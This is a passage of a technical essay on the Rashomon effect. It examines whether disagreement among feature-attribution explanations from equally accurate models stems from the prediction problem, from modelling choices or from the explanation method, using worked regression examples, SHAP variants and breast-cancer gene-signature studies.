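# Is explanation ambiguity inherent in a prediction problem or an artifact of model choice?

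## The question, with a two-feature example

An explanation of a machine-learning prediction is usually a list of the input features, with a number for how much each contributed. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that a short credit history counted for more than a low income. Engineers use such lists to look for faults in a model, scientists use them to learn which measurements bear on an outcome, and institutions use them to justify decisions to the people concerned. All of them run into trouble when another model trained on the same data is just as accurate and makes the same prediction, but its list is different.

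This happens often. Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named it the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts about a crime but give very different accounts of what happened. The source of the disagreement is still disputed. It may come from the data and the task, in which case more careful modelling would not remove it. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, compared models that predict a car's actions in traffic and suggested that the ambiguity "is an inherent property of the problem". The ambiguity may instead be an artifact of the many choices that people make when building models, since the task does not dictate these choices and different ones lead to different explanations. The method that turns a model into a list of numbers may also create much of the disagreement, even between models that hardly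 differ.

The right response depends on where the ambiguity comes from. If it comes from the prediction problem, the user should measure something new or accept several explanations. If it comes from how the model was built, a better rule for choosing among models would help. If it comes from the explanation method, the user has to decide what the numbers should measure before asking which are right.

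### Breiman's observation

Breiman gives the example of a linear regression with 30 candidate variables, from which an analyst wants the best equation that uses five. There are about 140,000 such subsets. Analysts usually keep the one with the lowest error, but many others generally come within 1% of it. Breiman wrote out three such equations as an illustration and observed that "each one tells a different story about which variables are important". Together they use 14 different variables, and the only variable that appears twice has a coefficient of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another. An analyst who saw just one of the three would form a definite view of what drives the outcome.

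He found the same thing in other kinds of models. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a decision tree quite unlike the original with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, each time from new random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, recalls that Breiman quoted an earlier warning from McCullagh and Nelder (1989) that data often support several models almost equally well. Breiman added the name "Rashomon effect", a range of examples and the argument that a good fit does not prove that a model describes how nature produced the data.

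His examples, however, do not settle where the multiplicity comes from, because a different thing varies in each. The regression models differ in their choice of variables, the trees in their sample, and the neural networks only in their random starting point, with data and architecture held constant. Saying more than "there are many good models" requires more precise terms.

### Problem, model and explainer

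A *prediction problem* consists of the joint distribution of inputs and outcome, the measured features, and the loss that a model should minimise, all fixed before anyone chooses a model. The loss penalises errors; in the example below, it is the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Every prediction problem has a lowest achievable expected loss, and a function that reaches it is a *Bayes-optimal predictor*. With squared error, this function gives the average outcome among cases that share the same feature values, so it does not depend on which model someone chooses.

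The modeller does choose a *model class*, the set of functions under consideration, such as sparse decision trees or neural networks of a given architecture. Within the class, the models that do about as well as the best one form the *Rashomon set*:

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f₀) + ε }

Here F is the model class, L(f) is the loss of model f, and f₀ is the best model in the class or some other reference model. The *tolerance* ε is the extra loss a model may have and still count as equally good.

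Definitions of the Rashomon set differ in how they limit the loss. Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, measures the distance from the lowest loss on the dataset at hand. Spieker and colleagues measure it from the loss of a reference model. They also distinguish a population version of the set, which nobody can compute because it uses the true expected loss, from a validation version, which estimates the loss on data held out from training. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, put a ceiling on the loss itself. They note that the set depends on the model class, the tolerance and, through the loss, the distribution of the data. The Rashomon set therefore depends on the analyst, who chooses the model class and the tolerance, as well as on the prediction problem. The tolerance has no natural value. Breiman's illustration used 1%, and Spieker and colleagues used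 5%.

Members of a Rashomon set can differ in their predictions as well as in their explanations. Hsu and Calmon study conflicting predictions, which they call predictive multiplicity. For example, one model would approve a loan applicant whom an equally accurate model would reject. The concern here is mostly with models that agree, or nearly agree, on the prediction but differ in their explanations.

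An *explainer* is the method that takes a model and an input and produces a *feature attribution*, that is, a score for each feature that states its contribution to the prediction. The best-known family of explainers is SHAP, which borrows the Shapley value from the theory of cooperative games. In a game, the Shapley value divides a payout among players who earned it jointly. SHAP treats the features as the players and the prediction as the payout. Suppose that the features become known one at a time, in some order. At each step the explainer records how much the expected output of the model changes, and it credits that change to the feature that has just become known. Since the change depends on which features came before, the explainer averages over all orders:

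φᵢ = average over all orders of [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

S is the set of features that precede feature i in a given order, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction.

The formula does not specify v. A model trained on ten features cannot produce an output from three, so the explainer has to handle the other seven somehow, and it can reasonably do so in more than one way. Choosing a way means choosing an *estimand*, the exact quantity that an explanation is meant to estimate. One estimand is how much this model's output would change if someone altered the applicant's income. Another is how much knowing the income helps us predict the model's output. Two explanations with different estimands can differ without either being wrong.

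### Where disagreement can enter

Explanations can disagree because of the prediction problem, the way the model is built, or the explainer. In the prediction problem, the main cause is *redundancy*, where different features carry the same information about the outcome. In model building, the possible causes are the model class, the penalty on complexity, the training algorithm, the random seed, and when training stops.

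The explainer's effect is fairly easy to isolate. If an analyst changes the explainer or its random seed while holding the model fixed, any change in the attributions is *explainer-induced disagreement*. If the analyst changes the model while holding the explainer fixed, any change is *model-induced disagreement*. This second kind can come from the problem itself, when two features are redundant and different models rely on different ones. It can also come from a careless training procedure, even when the problem has no redundancy. Disagreement between good models is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the problem caused it.

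*Explanation ambiguity* means that several different explanations meet the stated criteria, so it depends on which criteria the analyst sets. If the only criterion is a loss within 5% of the best, many explanations may qualify, but perhaps only one will if the model must also use as few features as possible.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers mostly measure disagreement among explanations by comparing feature rankings rather than raw scores. Two measures are common.

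*Top-k overlap* takes the k features with the largest attributions in each model, normally by absolute size, and compares the sets, ignoring order. If one model's top three features are age, income and debt, and another's are income, age and savings, the overlap is two thirds. Two random rankings of p features share on average a fraction k/p of their top k by chance. With 20 features, that is a quarter of the top five, and at k = 20 the overlap is complete for any two models. To correct for this, Spieker and colleagues report Fleiss' kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance and rescales the rest, so that 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means that all models pick the same features.

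*Kendall's W* uses the whole ranking. Let m models each rank p features. For every feature, add up the ranks it received; let S be the sum of the squared deviations of these totals from their mean. Then, if there are no ties,

W = 12S / (m²(p³ − p))

The denominator makes W equal to 1 when all models produce the same ranking. Suppose three models rank three features, two of them as 1, 2, 3 and the other as 2, 1, 3. The rank totals are 4, 5 and 9, their mean is 6, and S = 4 + 1 + 9 = 14. So W = 168/216, or about 0.78.

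The lower end of the scale is less intuitive. One might suppose that unrelated rankings give W = 0, but they do not. Legendre (2005), in *Species Associations*, a paper on the statistic's use in ecology, sets out the relation between W and the mean Spearman correlation over all pairs of rankings (a correlation computed on ranks, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones). In the notation used here it is

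W = ((m − 1) × mean correlation + 1) / m

When the rankings are independent, the expected correlation is zero, so the expected W for m models is 1/m. W averages 0.5 for two unrelated models and 0.01 for a hundred. A W of 0 between two models means they rank the features in exactly opposite orders.

Solving for the correlation gives

mean correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

For the three models above, this is (2.33 − 1)/2, or 0.67. Averaging the pairs directly gives the same result, since one pair of rankings has a correlation of 1 and the other two have 0.5. The conversion is useful whenever two studies, or two groups within a study, contain different numbers of models. For example, a W of 0.5 corresponds to a mean correlation of 0 with two models, 0.44 with ten and 0.49 with a hundred.

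### Two correlated features

Parikh mentions a regression on two predictors with a correlation of about 0.99. Models that rely mainly on one predictor, mainly on the other, or on a mixture of the two can all reach nearly the same error. This case is simple enough that we can calculate exactly how the problem, the tolerance and the sample each affect the result.

Let the outcome be

y = x₁ + noise

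where x₁ and x₂ are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have correlation r. The noise has mean 0 and variance σ² and is independent of both features. The outcome does not depend on x₂ except through its correlation with x₁. The Bayes-optimal predictor is simply x₁, and its loss is σ².

Take as the model class all linear models f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. (An intercept would not help, since all the means are zero.) The error of such a model is the noise plus (1 − w₁)x₁ − w₂x₂. Squaring this and taking the expectation gives σ² plus an excess:

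excess loss = (w₁ − 1)² + 2r(w₁ − 1)w₂ + w₂²

The Rashomon set contains every pair of weights for which this excess is at most ε. In the plane of w₁ and w₂, it is an ellipse centred on the best model, (1, 0). When r is close to 1, the ellipse is long and thin. Moving along its length shifts weight between x₁ and x₂, which hardly changes the predictions because the two features are nearly identical.

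How far can the weight on x₁ stray? For any given w₁, the value of w₂ that does least damage is r(1 − w₁). Putting this into the formula leaves an excess of (1 − r²)(w₁ − 1)². The weight on x₁ therefore ranges over

1 ± √(ε / (1 − r²))

Since both features have the same variance, it makes sense to rank them by the absolute size of their weights. For x₂ to outrank x₁, the set has to extend beyond the line w₁ = w₂. Among models on that line the cheapest is the plain average, with weights (½, ½), and its excess loss is (1 − r)/2. So for any positive r, there are models in the set that rank x₂ above x₁ as soon as

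ε > (1 − r)/2

Let the noise variance be 1 and the tolerance 5% of the best loss, so ε = 0.05. The table gives both quantities for several correlations.

| Correlation r | Range of the weight on x₁ | Excess loss beyond which x₂ can outrank x₁ | Ranking at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 to 1.22 | 0.500 | settled |
| 0.5 | 0.74 to 1.26 | 0.250 | settled |
| 0.9 | 0.49 to 1.51 | 0.050 | at the threshold |
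| 0.95 | 0.28 to 1.72 | 0.025 | open |
| 0.99 | −0.59 to 2.59 | 0.005 | open |

Moderate correlation barely affects the ranking, which becomes ambiguous only beyond r = 0.9. By r = 0.99, the set even contains models that give x₁ a negative weight, although x₁ is the only feature that affects the outcome. At r = 1, the two features are identical, so any weights that sum to 1 give the same predictions, and the ranking is ambiguous even at a tolerance of zero. This ambiguity comes from the complete redundancy of the features rather than from the modeller's choices.

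At r = 0.95 the explanation is less clear-cut. One end of the range is the model with weights of about (0.284, 0.680), which puts more than twice as much weight on x₂ as on x₁. The other end is (1.716, −0.680), where the weight on x₂ is the same size but negative. Both models have a loss of 1.05, against 1 for the best model, so they explain 47.5% of the variance instead of 50%, a difference many practitioners would ignore.

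Now suppose the noise variance is 0.1 instead, with the correlation still at 0.95. The tolerance, still 5% of the best loss, is then 0.005, well under the threshold of 0.025. The weight on x₁ stays between 0.77 and 1.23, and every model in the set ranks x₁ first. The features have the same joint distribution as before. Only the noise in the outcome has changed, and that noise is part of the prediction problem. So far, this supports the view that the ambiguity comes from the prediction problem.

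Noise has this effect only because the analyst set the tolerance as a percentage of the loss. The excess-loss formula does not contain σ². If the analyst kept ε at 0.05 in the low-noise problem, the ranking would be unsettled again, though few people would accept a loss 50% above the best. Cutting the tolerance to 2% in the high-noise problem would reduce ε to 0.02, which would settle the ranking there too.

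The model class also matters. Suppose the analyst allows only linear models with a single feature. The best model on x₂ alone has weight r, and its excess loss is 1 − r², or 0.0975 at r = 0.95. It fails the 5% tolerance, so every remaining model uses x₁. The smaller class therefore settles a ranking that the larger class left open, even though the problem and the tolerance are the same. Restricting the class does not always help, however. At r = 0.99, the model on x₂ alone has an excess loss of about 0.02 and passes, which leaves the analyst with some models that use only x₁ and others that use only x₂.

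### A fixed tolerance is not sampling error

The ranges of weights above describe models that are known to be slightly worse than the best but that the analyst has agreed to accept. Although the ranges look like confidence intervals, they don't reflect sampling error, because all the losses so far were expected losses over the whole population, as if the analyst had unlimited data.

Sampling error concerns the fitted model. An analyst who estimates the weights by least squares from n observations will not get (1, 0) exactly. The estimate of the weight on x₁ varies from sample to sample, and in about 95% of samples it falls within

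1 ± 1.96σ / √(n(1 − r²))

Correlation between the features widens this interval by the same factor as before, 1/√(1 − r²), which is probably why the two ranges are so easy to confuse. They differ in their dependence on n. The half-widths below are for r = 0.95 and noise variance 1.

| Observations | Half-width from sampling error | Half-width from a tolerance of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
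| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.72 |

With 100 observations, an analyst could hardly tell the two apart. The least-squares fit ranks x₂ above x₁ in roughly 6% of samples by chance alone. With 1,000 observations, this almost never happens, but the Rashomon set stays just as wide. With more data, we can estimate its boundary more precisely, but the boundary does not move inward.

The two ranges coincide when ε equals 1.96²σ²/n. For a tolerance of 5% of the best loss, that happens at about 77 observations, regardless of the correlation or the noise. With fewer observations, the 5% rule leaves out some models that the sample cannot exclude, and with more, it includes some that the sample can exclude. With 10,000 observations, there is no serious doubt that (0.284, 0.680) is a worse model than (1, 0). An analyst who still counts them as equally good must be judging that a 5% difference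 in loss does not matter for the model's use, which may be true.

More data does not eliminate the multiplicity in a Rashomon set whose tolerance the analyst keeps fixed. In this example, if the tolerance shrinks as the sample grows, the set closes in on the single model (1, 0) for every r below 1, but the set does not shrink if the tolerance stays fixed. People often claim that multiplicity goes away with enough data, and Parikh correctly limits this claim to the part that comes from finite samples and noise.

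### Changing the explainer

So far we have compared weights. Someone who wants to explain a single prediction would run an explainer, which requires choosing v, the rule for features whose values are not yet known. *Interventional SHAP* fills in the unknown features with values from their overall distribution, regardless of the known features. *Conditional SHAP* uses values from their distribution given the known features, which preserves the correlations in the data. Some authors call these marginal and observational SHAP, respectively. Which one to use has long been disputed, but only the difference between them matters here.

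For a linear model the interventional version is very simple. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give it as the weight times the distance of the feature from its mean, wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ). In the example the means are zero, so at the input x = (1, 1) the attributions are just the weights. For the conditional version, Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works out the case of two standardised features with correlation r:

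φ₁ = w₁x₁ + (r/2)(w₂x₁ − w₁x₂)

φ₂ = w₂x₂ + (r/2)(w₁x₂ − w₂x₁)

The same numbers follow from the definition. Take r = 0.95, the best model (1, 0), and the input (1, 1). The expected output is 0 with neither feature known, and 1 with x₁ known or with both known. With only x₂ known, the explainer fills in x₁ with its expected value given x₂ = 1, which is 0.95, so the expected output is also 0.95. If x₁ comes first, it adds 1 − 0 = 1 to the expected output, and if it comes second, it adds 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, so its average over the two orders is 0.525. For x₂ the two amounts are 0.95 and 0, and their average is 0.475. The table also includes the model (0.284, 0.680), from the edge of the Rashomon set, and the interventional values for both models.

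| Weights of the model | SHAP version | Expected output, x₁ known | Expected output, x₂ known | Prediction | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | interventional | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.284, 0.680) | interventional | 0.284 | 0.680 | 0.964 | 0.284 | 0.680 |
| (1, 0) | conditional | 1 | 0.950 | 1 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| (0.284, 0.680) | conditional | 0.930 | 0.950 | 0.964 | 0.472 | 0.492 |

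The two models make almost the same prediction, 1 and 0.964. Under interventional SHAP, their explanations differ greatly, with x₁ accounting for all of the prediction in one model and less than a third of it in the other. Under conditional SHAP, no attribution differs between the models by more than about 0.05. How much the models' explanations disagree therefore depends heavily on which explainer the analyst holds fixed when comparing them.

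Changing the explainer also produces large disagreement. With the model fixed at (1, 0), switching from interventional to conditional SHAP raises the attribution of x₂ from 0 to 0.475, although the model does not use x₂. That increase is about two thirds the size of the largest shift produced by changing the model under interventional SHAP.

One might hope that conditional SHAP at least makes the ambiguity go away, but by one common standard it does not. In both versions the model (1, 0) ranks x₁ first and the model (0.284, 0.680) ranks x₂ first. This is no accident of the numbers. Subtracting Rozenfeld's two formulas at the input (1, 1) gives

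φ₁ − φ₂ = (1 − r)(w₁ − w₂)

Under interventional SHAP, the same difference is w₁ − w₂. Conditional SHAP multiplies it by 1 − r, which is 0.05 here. As r approaches 1, the two attributions get closer, but they stay in the same order as the weights because the factor is positive.

The measures of agreement described earlier cannot distinguish the two versions. In both, the top-1 overlap between the models is 0, and Kendall's W is 0, the worst possible score for two models. A study that reported only rankings would record complete disagreement whether the attributions of x₁ were 1 and 0.284 or 0.525 and 0.472.

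## The case that the ambiguity belongs to the problem

The ambiguity belongs to the problem if several explanations would still fit the data even if an analyst had unlimited data, a perfect training algorithm and no attachment to a particular model class. Better modelling cannot remove this kind of ambiguity. It could arise because some measured features duplicate others, because the outcome is noisy, or because nobody measured a variable that matters.

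### Markov boundaries

Redundancy between features has an exact definition. A *Markov boundary* of an outcome is a set of features that, once known, leaves the other features with no further information about the outcome, and from which no feature can be dropped without losing information. Statnikov and Aliferis (2010), in *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity*, apply the idea to molecular signatures, which are models that predict a disease from gene measurements. They prove that a signature predicts as well as possible, with no superfluous genes, exactly when its genes form a Markov boundary.

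If an outcome has only one Markov boundary, all the best models without superfluous features use the same features. A condition called the intersection property guarantees that there is only one. Under this condition, if feature A adds nothing once feature B is known, and B adds nothing once A is known, then neither carries any information about the outcome beyond what the remaining features provide. The condition holds whenever every combination of feature values has some chance of occurring. The earlier example with two correlated features therefore has a single Markov boundary, x₁, for every correlation below 1.

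The property can fail when some combinations never occur. Two identical features are the obvious case, but the features need not be identical. Statnikov and Aliferis describe three genes A, B and C for which {A, C} and {B, C} are both Markov boundaries, although neither A nor B determines the other. A smaller example shows how this can happen. Let A be 0 half of the time, and 1 or 2 a quarter of the time each. Let B be 0 whenever A is 0, and otherwise let a fair coin decide whether B is 1 or 2. The outcome occurs with probability 0.8 if A is 0 and 0.3 otherwise.

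When A is 2, B can be either 1 or 2, and the correlation between the two features is only 0.82. But either feature is enough to determine whether A is 0, and nothing else about A or B affects the outcome, so {A} and {B} are both Markov boundaries. A model that uses only A and a model that uses only B make the same prediction in every possible case, so no amount of data can show that one predicts better. In the linear example, a correlation of 0.82 would have settled the ranking at a tolerance of 5%. Here either feature can be chosen even at a tolerance of zero. Correlation is therefore an unreliable guide to redundancy, which depends on whether two features share the information relevant to the outcome.

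The choice between boundaries can matter a great deal to a scientist. In the three-gene example, A is a cause of the outcome and B is only associated with it. An algorithm that returns {B, C} would lead a biologist to study the wrong gene, and no test of predictive accuracy would reveal the mistake.

Explanations were also less reliable in simulations when features overlapped. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, generated data from known relationships, trained models on it, and checked whether two popular explainers recovered the direction and relative strength of each feature's effect. Of the data properties they varied, correlation among features made the explainers least accurate, and other kinds of complexity made little practical difference. Correlation alone does not create a second Markov boundary, so this is evidence about near-redundancy,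 where models that rely on the wrong feature are slightly worse but still pass as good.

### Breast-cancer gene signatures

The longest-running dispute over redundancy concerns breast cancer. In the early 2000s, several groups used microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, to predict which tumours would spread. Their predictions were fairly successful, but the lists of genes they used had little in common. In *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005) cite two studies whose lists of 456 and 231 genes shared only 17. The groups had used different patients, chips and methods, any of which might have explained the mismatch. Ein-Dor and colleagues therefore analysed a single dataset with a single method.

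The data covered 96 patients and, after filtering, 5,852 genes. The outcome was whether a patient remained free of metastases for more than five years. The researchers who collected the data had ranked the genes by their correlation with the outcome and built a classifier from the top 70. Ein-Dor and colleagues ranked the genes on 77 of the patients and built further classifiers from the genes ranked 71 to 140, 141 to 210, and so on. Seven of these lower-ranked sets, including the genes ranked 701 to 770, predicted as well as the top 70. They repeated the procedure for 1,000 random divisions of the patients into training and test groups. In more than 70% of the divisions, at least one lower-ranked set did as well as the top set.

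The experiment does not quite establish that the seven sets are redundant, though redundancy is a natural explanation, since the sets have no genes in common and came from the same patients by the same method. Each test group had only 19 patients. If a classifier misjudges 30% of patients, chance alone shifts its number of errors in a group that size by about two, so different classifiers could look equally good. Two sets can also predict equally well by capturing different aspects of the disease, in which case a model with both sets would predict better than a model with either one. The sets are redundant only if the second adds nothing once the first is known, and Ein-Dor and colleagues did not test this.

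They also examined how much the top 70 genes depended on the choice of patients by repeatedly drawing 77 of the 96 patients and ranking the genes each time. Any two of these groups had at least 58 patients in common, but their lists shared only 33.7 of 70 genes on average. When they sampled with replacement, to imitate independent groups of patients, the overlap fell to 12.2. Two random lists would share about 0.8 genes, so the rankings contain real information, but they depend heavily on which patients are included. This result suggests that small samples cause the instability. With 77 patients, sampling error in a gene's correlation with the outcome is about 0.1, and the correlations of the important genes lie between 0.3 and 0.5. Errors of that size are enough to change which genes rank highest, because 1,234 genes were associated with the outcome, many with nearly equal correlations.

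In *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list* (2006), Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany estimated how many patients it would take to make the list stable. They treated each gene's measured correlation as its true correlation plus sampling noise, and calculated how much the lists from two independent samples would overlap. A typical overlap of 50% would take several thousand patients. Their calculation assumes that the measured rankings converge to a true ranking. That is reasonable for a list that ranks genes one at a time by correlation, but such a ranking can become perfectly stable even if many genes lower down carry the same information. The estimate therefore does not address whether other lists would predict equally well.

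Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, combined eight datasets into one with 1,372 samples, developed gene signatures independently on parts of it, and compared their genes and predictions. With 600 samples, the signatures shared on average only 16.56% of their genes. Their predictions agreed far more, up to 94.61% with just 300 samples. Sampling error can explain why the signatures differ, but such different signatures can classify nearly all patients the same way only if their genes carry much of the same information.

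In *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, Venet and colleagues (2011) compared each of 47 published signatures with 1,000 random sets of the same number of genes. Of the 47 signatures, 42 were associated with the outcome. But 11 had a weaker association than the median random set, and only 18 had a stronger association than 95% of the random sets. If random genes do this well, information about the outcome must be spread widely across the genome.

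A likely reason is proliferation, the rate at which tumour cells divide, which is linked to the activity of many genes. The 2008 *Meta-analysis of gene expression profiles in breast cancer* identified 524 genes associated with survival, and 71% of them varied closely with proliferation. *Pathway analysis reveals functional convergence of gene expression profiles in breast cancer* compared two published signatures with only two genes in common and found that they shared 142 groups of functionally related genes.

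Two papers dispute the random-signature result. Venet and colleagues included three signatures with no connection to cancer, one of them for social defeat in mice. *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* objects that these three signatures' associations with outcome were weak and came from a single group of patients. *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer*, a 2019 reply, argues that most random sets are no longer significant under a stricter test, and that published signatures do better than random ones. These are good reasons not to treat published signatures as worthless, but they weaken the case for redundancy less, because redundancy does not require random sets to match the best signatures. However, even a strong association with the outcome would not make a random set a Markov boundary, because another set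 might add predictive information.

Statnikov and Aliferis addressed that gap with an algorithm that searches for multiple Markov boundaries. After finding one, it removes some of that boundary's genes from the data, searches again, and keeps the new set if that set predicts equally well. In simulated data with 72 known boundaries, the algorithm recovered all 72. They then generated samples of 300 to 30,000 cases from a network modelled on real gene-expression data. If the multiplicity came only from small samples, the number of signatures should have kept falling towards one as the samples grew. It fell at first, but from 4,500 cases on it stayed between 160 and 644. After they set aside every signature that contained a smaller one, between 53 and 279 remained.

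This simulation is the best evidence in the gene literature that part of the multiplicity would remain even with unlimited data, though its strength depends on how closely the simulated network resembles real biology. The algorithm also uses a statistical comparison to decide whether signatures predict equally well, so it can accept signatures with very small true differences. Statnikov and Aliferis therefore also tested signatures from real patients, using six pairs of datasets in which the second came from a different laboratory or a different type of chip. In five of the six pairs, their signatures predicted as well in the second dataset as those of the best method they tried. The signatures were thus not just accidents of one sample, although datasets of this size cannot rule out small differences in how well they predict.

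Some of this redundancy is technical rather than biological. Statnikov and Aliferis list nine possible causes of multiple signatures, including chips that carry several probes for the same gene and data processing that inflates the correlations between genes. Because the measured features are part of the prediction problem, this redundancy belongs to the problem too, even when it comes from the chip's design.

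### Noise in the outcome

A second argument, based on the outcome rather than on redundancy in the features, is that a wide range of models will do about equally well when the outcome is noisy. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts with Noise* (Semenova, Chen, Parr and Rudin, 2023) developed a four-step version of this argument, which *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) summarises.

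1. Noise in the outcome makes a model's loss vary more from one sample to the next.
2. The gap between training and test performance therefore grows, and models overfit more easily.
3. The analyst notices this, for instance through cross-validation, and switches to a simpler model class.
4. In the simpler class, a larger fraction of the models come close to the best one.

That fraction is the *Rashomon ratio*, which *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2022) defines as the volume of the Rashomon set divided by the volume of the whole class. Rudin and colleagues illustrate the four steps with COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend.

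In classification, noise has an effect even if the analyst never changes the model class. Suppose that each label is wrong with probability ρ, regardless of the features. A model with an error rate of L on correct labels then has an error rate of

ρ + (1 − 2ρ)L

on the noisy ones. All differences between models shrink by the factor 1 − 2ρ. With 20% of labels wrong, a gap of five percentage points becomes a gap of three.

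Suppose the best model has an error rate of 5% on correct labels, and the Rashomon set includes every model whose loss is within 5% of the best. Those models can then have error rates up to 0.25 percentage points higher. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the best model's error rate rises to 23% and the tolerance to 1.15 points, which corresponds to a gap of 1.9 points on correct labels, nearly eight times as large as before.

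Label noise also makes it harder to find the better of two models. Suppose two models disagree on a tenth of all cases and their error rates, measured against correct labels, differ by two percentage points. The gap reaches 1.96 standard errors at about 960 cases if the labels are all correct, but at about 2,660 if 20% of them are wrong.

Under squared error, however, noise enlarges the set only if the analyst sets the tolerance as a percentage of the loss or has too little data to detect small differences. The same is true in the two-feature example, where the area of the set for a fixed tolerance is πε/√(1 − r²), whatever the noise. Semenova and colleagues likewise derive a formula for the volume of the set in linear regression, and note that the ratio does not always depend on the labels.

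The four-step argument also depends on more than the problem, because its third step is a decision by the analyst. A simpler class has fewer models, so the good ones can make up a larger share of it without being more numerous. If the simpler class is part of the original one and contains the same best model, every good model in it was already in the original Rashomon set. Rudin and colleagues reply that we can treat the simple models as representatives of the original class, so a large share of good ones among them implies many good models overall. That works if the simple models are spread fairly evenly through the original class. Either way, the noise is a property of the problem, and the analyst simplifies in response to it.

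A large Rashomon set doesn't always require noise. Rudin and colleagues point to MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images with very little noise, on which almost any method does well because the digits are easy to tell apart. They also describe the opposite extreme, in which a complicated function determines the labels without noise and the Rashomon set can be extremely small.

### Many good models as an opportunity

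Rudin and colleagues agree that the data are a major source of multiplicity, but they consider multiplicity mostly beneficial. Their main argument is that a large Rashomon set probably contains simple models. Suppose that every complex model has a simple one within distance δ of it. If the Rashomon set has room for ten non-overlapping balls of radius δ, each ball contains a simple model near its centre, so the set contains at least ten simple models that perform about as well as the complex ones.

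They illustrate this with a credit dataset from FICO, in which 23 features describe an applicant's credit history and the outcome is whether the applicant defaults on a loan. Seven kinds of models had test accuracies between 69.7% and 73.8%, each with a margin of about two points. A decision tree with only seven leaves reached about 72%. The table gives the accuracy of four of the models, and the factor by which the loss grows when an analyst shuffles the values of one feature. A value of 1.18 means the loss rises by 18%, and 1.00 means the model does not depend on the feature.

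| Model | Test accuracy | External risk estimate | Credit inquiries in the last six months | Share of revolving credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

The share of revolving credit in use is the most important of the three features for logistic regression and irrelevant to the additive model. This demonstrates the Rashomon effect but not its source, because the model class changes from row to row while the data stay the same. The values also describe each model's overall behaviour rather than why it makes a particular prediction.

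When many models perform well, Rudin and colleagues recommend finding all of them, where possible, and choosing one on grounds that the loss does not capture. A lender might require that the predicted risk never falls as the number of missed payments rises, or might look for the fairest model in the set. This is already practical for some simple model classes. The TreeFARMS algorithm, for example, finds every sparse decision tree whose loss, including a penalty for size, is below a chosen threshold. Its output for COMPAS included a set of the 1,365 best trees, which users can browse with an interactive tool.

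They also recommend choosing a model simple enough to read. Users of such a model don't need a separate explainer, so they avoid the disagreements that explainers create. But the explanation is still not unique. For the FICO data, Rudin and colleagues present both a small decision tree, which relies on interactions between features, and an additive model with no interactions. Both are about 72% accurate. A bank using either model could truthfully tell an applicant how it reached its decision, but could not claim that the data required it to decide for those reasons.

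### Variables nobody measured

An unmeasured variable can make explanations ambiguous by leaving several accounts of the world compatible with the data, or by making the measured features interchangeable. Parikh focuses on the first case and observes that more data of the same kind will not help.

Suppose half of the patients in a set of medical records took a drug. Of those who took it, 70% recovered, compared with 50% of the others. The severity of their illness, which nobody recorded, may have influenced who took the drug. If everyone had taken it, the recovery rate would have been somewhere between 35% and 85%, because we don't know how many of the untreated half would have recovered with the drug. If nobody had taken it, the rate would have been between 25% and 75%. The drug's effect could therefore be anything from −40 to +60 percentage points. Even a million more such records would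 not narrow this range, which follows from bounds that the economist Charles Manski derived in 1990. Parikh describes such a range as a Rashomon set with a tolerance of zero.

The direction of causation can be equally uncertain. Suppose X and Z are unrelated once we know Y. X may cause Y, which causes Z, or Y may cause both X and Z. Both accounts can fit the same data perfectly, but changing X would affect Z only in the first.

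In both of these examples, however, the rival accounts give the same best prediction. The difference between them matters only to someone estimating an effect in the world, such as how much the drug changes the chance of recovery, and can be ignored by someone who wants to know how a model uses its features. If we count such cases as explanation ambiguity, we are no longer talking about why two models have different feature attributions.

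The second effect does concern the models. Suppose the outcome equals an unmeasured variable u plus noise, each with variance 1. Two measurements, x₁ and x₂, each equal u plus an independent error with variance 0.5. The best linear model gives both measurements a weight of 0.4, so any positive tolerance admits some models that rank x₁ first and others that rank x₂ first, even though the correlation between x₁ and x₂ is only 0.67.

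Now suppose the analyst also measures u. The best model uses u alone. If we rank features by absolute weight times standard deviation, x₁ or x₂ can rank above u only in models with an excess loss above 0.078. At a tolerance of 5% (0.05 here), all linear models in the Rashomon set therefore rank u first. Measuring u settles a question that no amount of the old data could.

### What the best predictor leaves open

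The view that the problem causes the ambiguity faces a serious mathematical objection: under the usual losses, the problem has just one best predictor. With squared error, let m(x) be the average outcome among cases with features x. For any model f,

E[(y − f(x))²] = E[(y − m(x))²] + E[(f(x) − m(x))²]

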